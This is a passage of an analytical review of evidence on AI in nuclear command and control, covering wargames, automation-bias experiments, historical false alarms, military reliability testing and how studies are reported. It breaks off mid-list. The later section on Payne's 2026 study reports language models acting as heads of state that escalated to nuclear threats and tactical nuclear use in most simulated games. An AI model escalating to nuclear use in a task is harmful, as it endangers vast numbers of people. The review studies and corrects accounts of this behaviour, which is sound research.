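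Designers of games on cyber weapons faced this problem earlier. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that knowledge about these weapons is split among different groups, which makes the scenarios worse and the data less useful. The cyber study that Schechter co-wrote with Schneider dealt with this by investigating how people react "given assumptions about cyber technology" and by assuming a worst case.

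This defence works as long as the finding is stated with its assumption. A study can legitimately report that teams that trusted a near-certain exploit were more willing to use nuclear weapons. To claim that cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely, it would also need evidence that states have such exploits, which playing more games cannot provide.

Stating an AI tool's accuracy in a game is a particular problem because, for some tasks, nobody could know the figure. To establish from real cases that a tool recognises 95 per cent of nuclear attacks, to within 5 points, engineers would need to observe about 73 attacks. Rocket tests and satellite launches provide plenty of practice at detecting a launch, but none at recognising the start of a nuclear war. An officer would have to rely on results from simulated attacks without knowing how well they applied to real ones. A player given a card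 marked "95 per cent accurate" does not face that doubt, though that doubt may be what would make the officer hesitate.

### Players who are not presidents

The cyber game had a mixed group of players, nineteen per cent of them under thirty. The sessions in Norway and Argentina drew mostly naval officers, the one in Thailand drew Indian and Pakistani experts, and the one at Stanford drew technologists, policy experts and diplomats. The online players ranged from students to a former head of state.

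A varied sample makes it less likely that an effect belongs to one profession. Schneider and colleagues also argue that groups represent real decisions better than individuals do, because leaders have advisers. These are good reasons to trust the direction of an effect, but weaker reasons to think its size would be the same for a president, who has spent a career winning power and would have to answer for the result. The researchers suggest breaking their sample down to see how expertise and culture affect play.

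An average across teams also doesn't show how much the teams differ in their likelihood of using nuclear weapons, which matters when one person decides. If 21 per cent of teams use them, every team might have had a 21 per cent chance of doing so, or about a fifth might have been almost certain to launch and the rest almost certain not to. Researchers cannot tell these apart when each team plays only once. In the first case the danger comes from the crisis itself, while in the second it depends almost entirely on who is in office.

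### Imaginary stakes

No one dies when a player orders a launch in a wargame, but defenders of wargames argue that good games are absorbing. Schneider and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". Their own players spent about three hours arguing with colleagues over a detailed scenario, which is more demanding than filling in a survey.

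Absorption in a game makes players more likely to think the problem through, but it does not reproduce fear, exhaustion or responsibility for millions of lives. It is not clear which way the missing stakes bias the results. Players may launch more readily because the dead are imaginary, or hold back more readily because restraint has no consequences. The player who wanted to "avoid nuclear war at all cost" lost nothing by holding back, since the cyber game had no adjudication and the invaders could not take more territory.

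Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little empirical research on what makes some wargames better than others. They list immersion, expertise and group influence among the subjects that still need study. So although the usual defence on stakes is plausible, researchers have hardly tested it.

### The pull towards action

Games push players towards action, as League and Dawson point out, whereas real governments can wait weeks before acting on a problem. A game's design can add to this bias. The response form in the cyber game listed sixteen actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, but not waiting. A team could still tick very few boxes and describe a cautious plan in its own words.

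This bias cancels out in an experiment only if it affects both groups equally. If it raised nuclear use by five points in each group, the difference between them would not change. But a handout announcing a new exploit also gives a team a way to act on the bias, and people who find an unusual capability in their briefing may assume that the organisers want to see it used. The bias towards action is then stronger in the group that receives the handout, and the researchers will count part of it as the effect of the exploit. An AI adviser could have the same effect simply because it is the most interesting item in the briefing.

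A decoy would help to measure the effect of novelty. Teams without the exploit could get a handout about an equally novel capability with no bearing on nuclear weapons, such as a new way to trace the rival's finances. If these teams also became more aggressive, novelty would explain part of the result.

Players can resist the temptation. In the first scenario, many teams held back the exploit for fear of nuclear retaliation. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability left the rival's command system alone "to avoid unintended effects". So the bias is not overwhelming, but it could still matter when a conclusion depends on five teams.

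### Sponsors and their questions

A sponsor can affect a study without altering the data, by deciding which questions to fund and which players are available. In the cyber study, several host institutions also contributed time and participants. The researchers did not pay the players, but many were attending a larger event as part of their jobs. People whose employers send them to security events are not a random sample, even of officials, and may well take new military technology more seriously than their colleagues do.

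Disclosure is the normal safeguard against hidden interests, and it works fairly well. Schneider and colleagues name the contributing institutions and have published their replication files, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis. League and Dawson call for a large programme of AI wargaming with substantial computing power, and write that it will need the national laboratories, "including Lawrence Livermore, where we both work". Readers can give the proposal less weight for that reason, but the case for controls and repeated runs does not depend on who makes it.

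Disclosure does not help with studies that nobody commissioned. A sponsor worried about AI will pay for games in which AI causes trouble. It has less reason to pay for games that run the same crises with ordinary software or tired human analysts. Only that comparison would show whether AI is the problem. Funders could correct this cheaply by requiring a condition without AI in every game they support.

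### Mostly American knowledge

Public information about NC3 is largely American, and so were most of the cyber game's players. Jensen and colleagues warn that two authors wrote the benchmark's scenarios, and that their institutional and national perspective may have affected what the scenarios cover. Other specialists reviewed the scenarios, and military officers judged every scenario in a subset to be valid, but reviewers with a similar background can easily miss the same things.

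Setting a game in fictional countries only partly keeps out players' assumptions about real ones. In the cyber game, 59 per cent of players said they had thought of a particular country while playing. Their answers ranged from India and Pakistan to Kuwait, Germany and Venezuela, with no pattern by session, so the players did not all have the same war in mind.

American players particularly struggled to see why a state would fight over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic asset. Many explained the war by pointing to a port that appeared only in their briefing booklets. A player from a country with a disputed border might have understood the war without the port. Invented names therefore protect against bias about a specific rival, but much less against assumptions about what is worth fighting for.

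### AI that is soon out of date

Results for language models soon become outdated, and so can results from studies in which human players read a description of the AI on a card. Over years of sessions, players can become used to AI at work, so the same sentence about "an AI recommendation" may mean something different to players in the last session than it did to those in the first.

Researchers can reasonably reply that a method remains useful after the model it tested is replaced. Anyone with the scenarios and code can rerun an old test on a new system in days, and a finding about deadlines or objectives becomes more credible each time it reappears. This argument applies mainly to studies that publish their materials, and is weak for a one-off game documented only in a summary.

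Repeating a test on new models conflicts with experimental control. Companies can update a hosted model in the middle of a study, so that the first hundred runs would use a different version from the second hundred. League and Dawson suggest using models that researchers can store on their own computers, which keeps the version fixed. They concede that this rules out the most advanced commercial systems, which may be the ones officials consult. They would therefore compare the stored models with the commercial ones in a separate study, which would need repeating whenever the commercial systems changed.

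## How results are checked against other evidence

Wehsener and colleagues write that their interviews, panel discussions and tabletop exercise "validated many well-established risks". These risks include states racing to put AI into nuclear systems before a rival does, and attackers poisoning an algorithm's data until officials no longer know what to believe. In engineering, validating a system means showing that it does its intended job, and the exercise's players wanted the AI tools validated in this way. Experts who already knew about the risks discussed them and found them worrying, but nobody put the risks through a comparable test.

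Hearing experts repeat a concern is weak evidence for it, because they would probably repeat it whether or not it was justified. If specialists would mention data poisoning 95 per cent of the time when it was a serious danger to NC3, and 90 per cent of the time when it was a minor one, then someone who thought the two equally likely should raise their estimate that the danger is serious from 50 to only about 51 per cent after hearing it mentioned. The players' greater confidence in human sources than in machines is more informative, because the usual worry is that people trust machines too much, and so the opposite result was expected.

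New evidence checks a result only if it could have contradicted it. Researchers have four main ways to look for such evidence:

- Replication repeats a study with new participants. Rerunning the original data catches mistakes in the analysis, but not an unusual sample.
- Comparison across methods puts the same question to a different kind of study. Agreement is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses.
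- Comparison with history looks at whether people in real crises, or in old games, behaved as the result would predict.
- System testing measures the actual equipment and crews. For NC3, only governments can do it.

Studies seem to contradict one another on whether people trust machine advice too little or too much, so the question is a good one to check in these ways.

### Too little trust or too much

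In the exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), players discounted information from the machines. In the cyber wargame, some teams with a vulnerable command system planned to let machines launch nuclear weapons. The IST players seem to have trusted machines too little, and these teams far too much.

People trust a tool too much when they accept its wrong answers and too little when they reject its right ones, and the same crew can do both in one shift. The two games had no record of which machine advice was right or wrong, so their results cannot show that any player's trust was misplaced.

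*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) provides such a record from a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents looked at pictures of aeroplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the aeroplane's features obscured.

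In most rounds, respondents then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Half the advice was wrong by design, so it would have contradicted a respondent's first answer in only about half of those rounds. If respondents changed an answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so about 46 per cent of the time.

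Deferring to advice may have been reasonable rather than biased, because the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice answers right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse by deferring to an adviser with extensive training, though an officer who has read radar screens for fifteen years might do much worse. Consistent with this explanation, people who got every practice answer wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect scores.

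### Whether knowing more about AI helps

Wehsener and colleagues wondered whether greater familiarity with AI would help policymakers judge it. Horowitz and Kahn scored people on an index that combined factual knowledge of AI, general familiarity and practical experience. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose with scores to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that beginners are wary, people who know a little are overconfident in the technology, and people who know a lot understand its limits. If so, a short course on AI could initially make an official too trusting.

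The rise is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients give a rate of 16 per cent only at an index score of 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where they give about 19 per cent, which is hardly different from the rate for beginners.

A fall in switching also does not show whether people were rejecting good or bad advice. In a further analysis of respondents who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Knowledge therefore seems to have made them better at choosing which advice to take.

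Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. The survey is consistent with that but cannot establish it, because it compared different people at one time. People who have written software may already have been more careful with advice before they had any experience with computers.

### Believing in a machine that threatens

The teams that automated their forces in the cyber wargame hoped that the enemy would believe the automated threat and hold back. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested how people facing such a threat might react. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO attacks its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect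 a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

The first study involved 800 British adults in September 2023. People who read about the automated threat rated the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed Putin's line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. More of them also strongly opposed crossing the line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent).

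Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. They removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the contrast. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The replication shows that the result on believability depended less on the wording.

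A third study gave both versions, in random order, to 117 British members of parliament. The members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, but their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or that they thought backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters.

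These results partly support the reasoning of the teams that automated, but they do not show that people trust machines to be right. In the first study, the public believed the machine would carry out its threat, but also thought an accidental launch more likely under automation, by over 13 points. Real governments would also have to judge whether such a machine existed. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz noted that this would be extremely hard to verify, and that a state has an incentive to bluff if merely claiming to have one brings an advantage.

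### How much of the clash is real

| Evidence | Participants | What they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST exercise | Policy and AI specialists | How far to rely on AI tools described to them | More confidence in human sources |
| Cyber wargame | Teams with a vulnerable command system | How to keep the ability to retaliate | Some chose automated launch |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Whether to accept advice about an aeroplane | Changed 23% of answers |
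| Schwartz and Horowitz | British public and members of parliament | Whether to defy a rival's automated threat | Automation made some less willing |

Much of the disagreement comes from using "trust" to describe different decisions. A commander could, without contradiction, reject an AI tool's warning, automate retaliation because communications may fail, and fear an enemy's automated system.

The IST and survey results conflict directly, because the IST players discounted machine advice and the survey respondents often accepted it. The advisers' track records may partly explain the difference. In the survey, people deferred to a well-trained human more than to a well-trained AI, but preferred an AI still in testing to a human at the same stage. IST's players compared human intelligence, which officials have learned to judge, with tools that came without full accuracy statistics. Survey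 respondents would probably have favoured the human in that comparison too.

The stakes also differed. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents lost nothing by misidentifying an aeroplane, whereas IST's players were advising on a fictional nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious. But higher stakes do not always make people avoid machines. For the vulnerable teams in the cyber game, keeping humans in charge was also risky, because an attack on the command system might have left them unable to retaliate.

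Differences in sample and time pressure could also matter. The survey respondents were members of the public who had a few seconds to look at each picture, while IST's players were professionals who could argue about a tool at length. Horowitz and Kahn defend their sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, so White House officials would be the wrong comparison. That is reasonable for their task, but it makes the survey better evidence about a radar operator than about a president. Both results could be correct if operators accept a machine's reading and leaders then doubt the report based on it.

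### What old games can check

Declassified game records show how earlier officials behaved in imagined nuclear crises. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of American political-military games that included senior officials. The records contain players' explanations as well as their moves, because participants debated their decisions afterwards. According to the article's summary, players held back from nuclear attacks partly to avoid retaliation, but also because they feared for their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

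Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how often players raised various considerations in 26 games played between 1958 and 1972. Players mentioned deterrence in twelve games, the limited military usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, and reputation in eight. They raised ethics in only two or three and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

Ludvik finds about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In one game from 1972, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting and also doubted that they could control escalation. Pauly coded this as deterrence, though an explanation based on military usefulness fits just as well. Interpreting the results also depends on the scenarios, but Pauly's online appendix describes the first game only as a "Poland crisis". Readers would have to consult the original game records to learn whether the Soviet Union was merely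 suppressing unrest inside its own bloc, in which case the absence of an American nuclear strike would need little explanation.

Pauly found that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This seems to conflict with Schneider's observation that students often play much as senior practitioners do. Both could be true if students start out less cautious but react similarly to a change in the scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a meta-analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded to changes as the public did, and other studies that found large gaps between the two groups in basic support for nuclear use. A game with students could therefore give a fair estimate of how much an AI adviser changes behaviour, but a badly wrong estimate of how often leaders would launch. Elites do not always respond as the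 public does, though, and the members of parliament did not share the public's view that automation made the threat more believable.

Old games also offer some evidence of how realistic games can be. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had taken part in some of Schelling's games a few months earlier, remarked that the crisis demonstrated "how realistic Schelling's games are". This is one man's impression, although few people have been able to compare such a game with a real crisis. The games can't be used to check how AI affects decisions, because none of the players had an AI adviser of the kind now under discussion.

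### What false alarms can check

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. As Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts, Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested, and he later received a reprimand for not following protocol.

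The Petrov case shows that a warning system can report an attack that is not happening and that an officer can disbelieve it, but it is poor evidence of how often officers would do so. Petrov's doubts rested partly on the system's short record, and he might have found it harder to question one that had worked well for ten years. The cases historians can study are also skewed toward false alarms that did not end in nuclear war, because one that did might have left nobody to record it.

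In other accidents, by contrast, operators deferred to the automation. In 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft although humans were supervising it. In two of these accidents, which Horowitz and Kahn describe and which killed three people, the automated identification system made an error, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also examine air-defence incidents, alongside accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it.

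These accidents show that trained crews can trust a machine too much, which the IST players' distrust might have put in doubt. But investigators study accidents because something went wrong, and to calculate how often crews accept a machine's mistake, they would also need every case in which an operator noticed the mistake and carried on working. Few people record those cases.

There are so few cases that any estimate of probability has to rely partly on expert judgement. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews methods for assessing these risks, using unclassified information, and describes risk assessment as "complex and often controversial". It also notes that the threats have changed along with adversaries' leaders, capabilities and aims. Anyone who pools incidents from 1983 and 2026 is therefore assuming that the two periods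 are alike in the ways that affect the risk. Expert opinion is not an independent check on the historical record either, since nearly every expert on nuclear risk has heard of Petrov. Structured elicitation can show how far experts' estimates differ before they confer, but it does not increase the number of cases they can learn from.

### How the military measures its own crews

The US military measures how well its nuclear command procedures work, but the results are secret. The rules for these measurements are in SI 526-01, a June 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) explains how the measurement system works in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

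The instruction gives crews and their procedures a reliability figure, as engineers would for a missile. The figure is the probability that a crew will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to commit the weapon. It covers the period from sending the order to weapon release, during which the crew must receive, decode and authenticate the message and operate the locks that prevent unauthorised use. Each military service estimates the probability that crews receive the order and the probability that they complete every step within the time limit. Where feasible, a test flight begins with an exercise order, so that it tests the people and communications as well as the missile.

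With Strategic Command's approval, each service may choose its own formula, such as a moving average of recent tests or a cumulative record. This can make their figures hard to compare. A crew that failed often five years ago and never since would score better on a moving average than on a cumulative record.

Separate tests grade the radio links through which aircraft can send launch commands to missile silos. A link that works 99 per cent of the time gets a green grade, and one that works less than 96 per cent of the time gets a red. Telling such close rates apart takes many tests. Even with 100 attempts a year, a link whose true success rate was 97 per cent would get a green grade about one year in five.

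Strategic Command uses the crew figure to find weaknesses and trends, but leaves it out of its calculation of the chance that a weapon will reach its target:

P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(weapon works) × P(gets through defences) × P(avoids terrain).

Hayes shows why this matters with invented numbers, since the real ones are secret. If a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 per cent of the time, the combined probability of success is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, but a commander who saw only the missile's figure would expect a 90 per cent chance.

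Hayes also doubts that peacetime tests can predict performance in a nuclear war. He cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who argued that a single probability of communication under attack would mean little because it depends on so many uncertain assumptions. Satellites and relay aircraft would be lost, radio conditions would change and operators would improvise. This is a strong objection to using the test figures as wartime forecasts, but they are still useful for finding faults, because a link that fails in peacetime is unlikely to work better under attack.

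For research on AI, the larger limitation is that the crew figure covers only what happens after a valid order. Like the always/never rule, it does not account for whether the president gave that order because of a false warning. Crews that all launched on time would get a perfect reliability score even if an AI tool had led the president to believe, wrongly, that an attack was under way.

### Testing AI together with its operators

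Hayes argues that the measures in SI 526-01 suit an older, slower-changing command system, and that AI will require new ones. He proposes recording how accurately an AI tool detects threats, how often it raises false alarms or misses real attacks, how well it withstands deceptive inputs, and how long people and software take to work together. He would also measure crew reliability separately for normal operations, blocked intrusions and damaged networks. Strategic Command may have updated the instruction since 2020, so some of this may already be under way.

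*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy fellow's proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends testing for automation bias by having human operators work with the AI in conditions as close as possible to real use, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Other tests would measure how often the system invents information, using data relevant to its job. Specialists would also attack the system to see how the software and its operators respond. Strategic Command and several other agencies would write the framework, and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would help put it into practice.

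Tests like these could settle whether a particular crew trusts a particular tool too much or too little, because the testers would know the right answers. Suppose crews assess 1,000 recorded radar tracks with a tool that gets 100 of them wrong. If they accept 40 of its 100 mistakes and reject 45 of its 900 correct answers, they are missing 40 per cent of its errors and needlessly overruling 5 per cent of its correct answers. A second group of crews could assess the same tracks unaided. If they got only 20 of those 100 difficult tracks wrong, the tool would be misleading crews on tracks they would have judged better without it. Repeating the test at the end of a night shift would show how many errors fatigue adds.

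A wargame cannot provide such a score, because nobody knows whether a president should wait another four minutes. It can show how a group of leaders might respond to the crew's report, such as by asking for a second source, calling the rival's leader or putting their forces on alert. It can also reveal problems that no one thought to include in a test. For example, IST's players were willing to keep a doubtful tool running during a crisis to measure its accuracy. A test of warning crews would be unlikely to uncover that idea, because people several levels above them would make that decision.

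The two methods can still improve each other. Wargame designers usually have to invent the AI's accuracy. With test results, they could instead use the error rates of real crews working with a real tool. Testers could take situations from wargames, such as an adviser demanding a yes-or-no answer while two sensors disagree, and measure how operators perform in them.

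## How results are reported and used

Test crews and game designers can learn from one another only if each group publishes enough for the other to use. Many people who cite a study of AI in NC3 have read only a summary of it or a news story about it. A few reporting conventions partly determine how much of the evidence reaches them.

### Who said it

Many policy meetings adopt the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker or anyone else who attended. IST used it throughout the project that included its 2023 exercise. The rule protects, for example, a serving officer who admits that her colleagues seldom question a warning display. Without it, she might stay quiet or repeat official policy.

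Leaving remarks unattributed also hides the speakers' interests. Wehsener and colleagues call for more federal spending on AI safety research and list four priorities that participants suggested for it. The project had recruited researchers from that field, so some of those participants may have hoped to receive some of the money. The proposal may still be sound, but it would carry more weight coming from Pentagon officials than from likely grant applicants, and readers cannot tell which made the suggestions. They also cannot tell whether three similar remarks came from three people or from one person who repeated the point.

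The rule allows hosts to disclose more than they tend to. Wehsener and colleagues attribute one quotation to a "former senior U.S. government participant" and, in a footnote, credit a technical participant with a point about red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. If they had labelled every contested view this way, readers could have seen whether distrust of machine advice came mainly from engineers or from officials. The rule also permits a headcount, but they do not give one.

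Secrecy can also make published results misleading or incomplete. When a meeting uses no classified material, the hosts can publish whatever people say. But a participant who knows from classified work that a premise is false cannot correct it, and readers may mistake that silence for agreement. An unclassified summary of a classified game protects real plans and capabilities, but officials may have to remove the fact that decided the outcome, such as how long a warning system took to confirm an attack.

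### How many people "participants" means

In its 2026 account, the Federation of American Scientists attributes views to "a panelist", "some attendees", "several speakers", "multiple participants" and "participants", without defining any of these terms. Such wording lets the hosts report views without holding a vote on every sentence, and it protects a lone dissenter whom colleagues could easily identify.

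Descriptions of how many participants held a view can also mislead. According to the executive summary, "some attendees noted" that compromising existing fail-safes or nuclear command and control is unacceptable. In the next sentence, participants "also agreed" that the risks of some systems, such as AI-enabled surveillance, can be reduced without making the systems less useful. Read literally, this wording suggests that participants were more united about AI surveillance than about protecting the fail-safes. A few people probably made the point about fail-safes and nobody felt the need to repeat it, since it is hard to believe that many people at such a meeting would defend compromising one.

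On surveillance, the detailed findings are also weaker than the summary. Participants "noted" that AI could improve the processing of surveillance data, but the hosts do not mention any agreement about reducing the risks.

"Agreed" could mean that people voted, that several nodded, or that nobody objected. The hosts do not mention a vote. If nine of 60 people disagree with a statement and each has a one-in-ten chance of saying so, the chance that the note-taker hears no objection is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. An anonymous poll at the end of the day would let the hosts report, for example, that 41 people agreed, nine disagreed and ten had no view.

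### Four reports compared

The table compares what readers can learn from four of the main studies.

| | Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | Jensen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 60, from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy | Senior officials and AI researchers; no number | 580 players in 115 teams, with figures on age, profession and nationality | No players; two specialists wrote the scenarios, a third person checked them and eight models answered |
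| Funding or support | Future of Life Institute | US State Department | Host institutions contributed time and participants | Researchers work at CSIS and Scale AI |
| Scenario text | No scenario; both background papers in full | A chart of the rounds | Materials for running the game are online | Rules for writing and varying 151 scenarios |
| Dissent | "Some attendees" and similar phrases; no counts | Describes disagreements; no counts | Team plans and a survey of each player | How often a model's five answers differed |
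| Data | None | None | Replication files | Rates by model, subject and country advised |
| Stated limits | Participants do not necessarily endorse the options; nothing on method | No section on limits, but a remark that less technical players would probably have differed | Extreme exploit, single move | Multiple-choice format, particular model versions, writers' perspective |

The most serious gap is in the IST report. Wehsener and colleagues write that "the full design documentation can be found in the Appendix", but the six-page appendix has no scenarios, role sheets or descriptions of the AI tools. It contains twelve scales of confidence-building measures, most running from a public statement by one official to an agreement among many states. The researchers also promise the research questions behind each scenario "below", but a chart of the rounds follows instead.

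This may be an editing mistake, because the contents page lists the appendix only as "Confidence Building Measures Scales". Even so, outsiders cannot see what players read about CasX and DialY, the two targeting tools they judged so differently.

The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* offers the materials needed to teach or host the cyber wargame. A critic who thinks the handouts made the vulnerability sound less certain than the exploit can therefore rewrite them and run the game again.

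The benchmark's results include how often the same source contradicts itself, which meeting hosts rarely measure. The researchers' affiliations also matter, because Scale AI does business with the Pentagon, including on the testing of language models. It may therefore benefit from a finding that such models need more testing, though that does not make the finding wrong.

An open report can still be wrong. Readers can follow the reasoning behind IST's distinction between generating a hypothesis and verifying it, so they can judge that distinction without data. But they need data to judge the claim that players had more confidence in human sources than in machines, because it depends on how many players felt that way and what they had read.

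### From 95 per cent of games to 95 per cent of the time

Payne's paper of 17 February 2026 contains two different results that both come to 95 per cent. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, and both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 20 of the 21. He also writes that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than signalling. This is clearest when the count is of players instead of games, as these figures, worked out from his percentages for each model, show:

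| What is counted | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side reached the level | 21 of 21 (100%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Games in which both sides did | 20 of 21 (95%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Players, counting both sides of every game | 41 of 42 (98%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |

None of these figures is a share of decisions. The models made 658 decisions, and Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats, for which he could observe the opponent's response. If the only other nuclear-level actions came on the last turn of a game, when the opponent could not respond, the total was at most 310, or about 47 per cent of all decisions.

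Eight days after the paper appeared, the political news site PJ Media published *Three Top AI Models in Simulated War Games Recommended Using Nukes* (2026), with a headline that ended "95 Percent of the Time". The article drew on reports by New Scientist and the news site Implicator.AI. It cautions that the games don't "prove" anything, but someone who saw only the headline would expect an AI adviser to call for a nuclear strike almost every time anyone consulted it.

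The word "recommended" is a separate mistake, because Payne's models played heads of state and ordered the strikes themselves, with no human to advise. Others had already applied the result to advisers, though more carefully. On 23 February, Clark (2026) used the study in *Import AI 446* to ask what will happen to conflict when everyone takes advice from AI systems. Payne made the same connection in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, saying that militaries already use language models in decision support.

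Their concern is reasonable, but they are inferring how models would behave in one role from how they behaved in another. Jensen and colleagues did ask models for recommendations, so their benchmark comes much closer to measuring what the headline described. Every model in it chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

Other outlets varied in accuracy. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* correctly reported that at least one side used tactical weapons in 95 per cent of the conflicts. TechRadar's *AI treated nuclear threats as a routine strategy* applied the figure to threats. Its headline gave the figure as a share of games, but the line below gave it as a share of "the time".

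Axios kept the number of games but added that all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, although GPT-5.2 reached that level in only nine of its 14 appearances. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude "advocated nuclear strikes in 64% of runs". In the paper, Claude reached the level of strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent of its appearances and tactical use in 86 per cent. The newspaper therefore reported threats as strikes and gave too low a figure for strikes.

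The study also appears in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The AI-generated entry, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), classes the study as a hazard. The entry's title is accurate if any nuclear use counts as nuclear war, but full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times in the study, twice by accident. An official who searches the database may remember only the title, even though the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views.

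King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) was published on 27 February, after most of these stories, so it did not start the confusion, but it did not clear it up either. The headline does not mention that 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides signalled. At least one side signalled in every game. Further down, a quotation from Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. The announcement does not explain that these are separate results.

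Payne himself made another error in his essay, where he applied the paper's 25 per cent de-escalation rate to tactical nuclear use. Axios then reported the same figure for nuclear use.

Several outlets also quoted Payne's remark that the nuclear taboo seems weaker for machines than for humans. No humans played his game, so he was comparing simulated wars with the restraint real leaders have shown since 1945. Almost any game would look reckless by that standard. Human players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of the SIGNAL games, for example. Payne has put his code and full results online, so anyone can count the decisions again and separate the threats from the strikes.

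### What governments have done with games

Advocates of wargaming, including Rautenbach, cite Proud Prophet as a game that changed policy. The US National Defense University ran it in June 1983. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the political scientist Paul Bracken writes that the defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer secretly took part. By his account, limited nuclear strikes meant to force a settlement led to an all-out exchange in the game, and several fashionable ideas about controlled nuclear war then lost favour in Washington.

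The timing fits, but there were other possible causes. Ronald Reagan had already said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, and the television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". American planners also kept limited nuclear options after 1983, so the game did not end official interest in them. A memo or revised war plan that cited the game would be much better evidence than the timing, but officials have released only part of the record.

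Even if Proud Prophet did change minds, it was a single game. If it had ended in a ceasefire, the same officials might have concluded that limited nuclear war was manageable.

Officials can also have trouble learning from their own games. In *Defense Analysis* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed wargaming across the Defense Department. It found barriers to sharing information about games, and no standard education or qualifications for the people who run them. An officer planning a game on AI warning tools may therefore not know that another part of the department has already run one. The review did not examine AI in NC3.

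There is no known public document from 2025 or 2026 in which a government credits an exercise on AI in NC3 with changing its policy. The Pentagon's director for NC3 attended IST's scenario exercise in April 2025, and two members of Congress gave their views at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026. Attendance is weak evidence that they used the results. However, a secret game could already have influenced policy, and IST's final recommendations are not due until late 2026.

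Results could influence legislation. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress support limits on AI in nuclear decisions through oversight, reporting requirements and the annual defence authorisation bill. A congressional aide could easily copy that option into a draft, but would probably leave out the accompanying note that no individual participant necessarily endorses it.

### What a report should disclose

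Each of these items would have prevented or exposed a problem described above:

- How many people took part, what kinds of work they do and how the organisers chose them. IST's report gives no number.
- Who paid, and whether participants could benefit from the recommendations. IST's readers cannot tell who proposed the priorities for AI safety funding.
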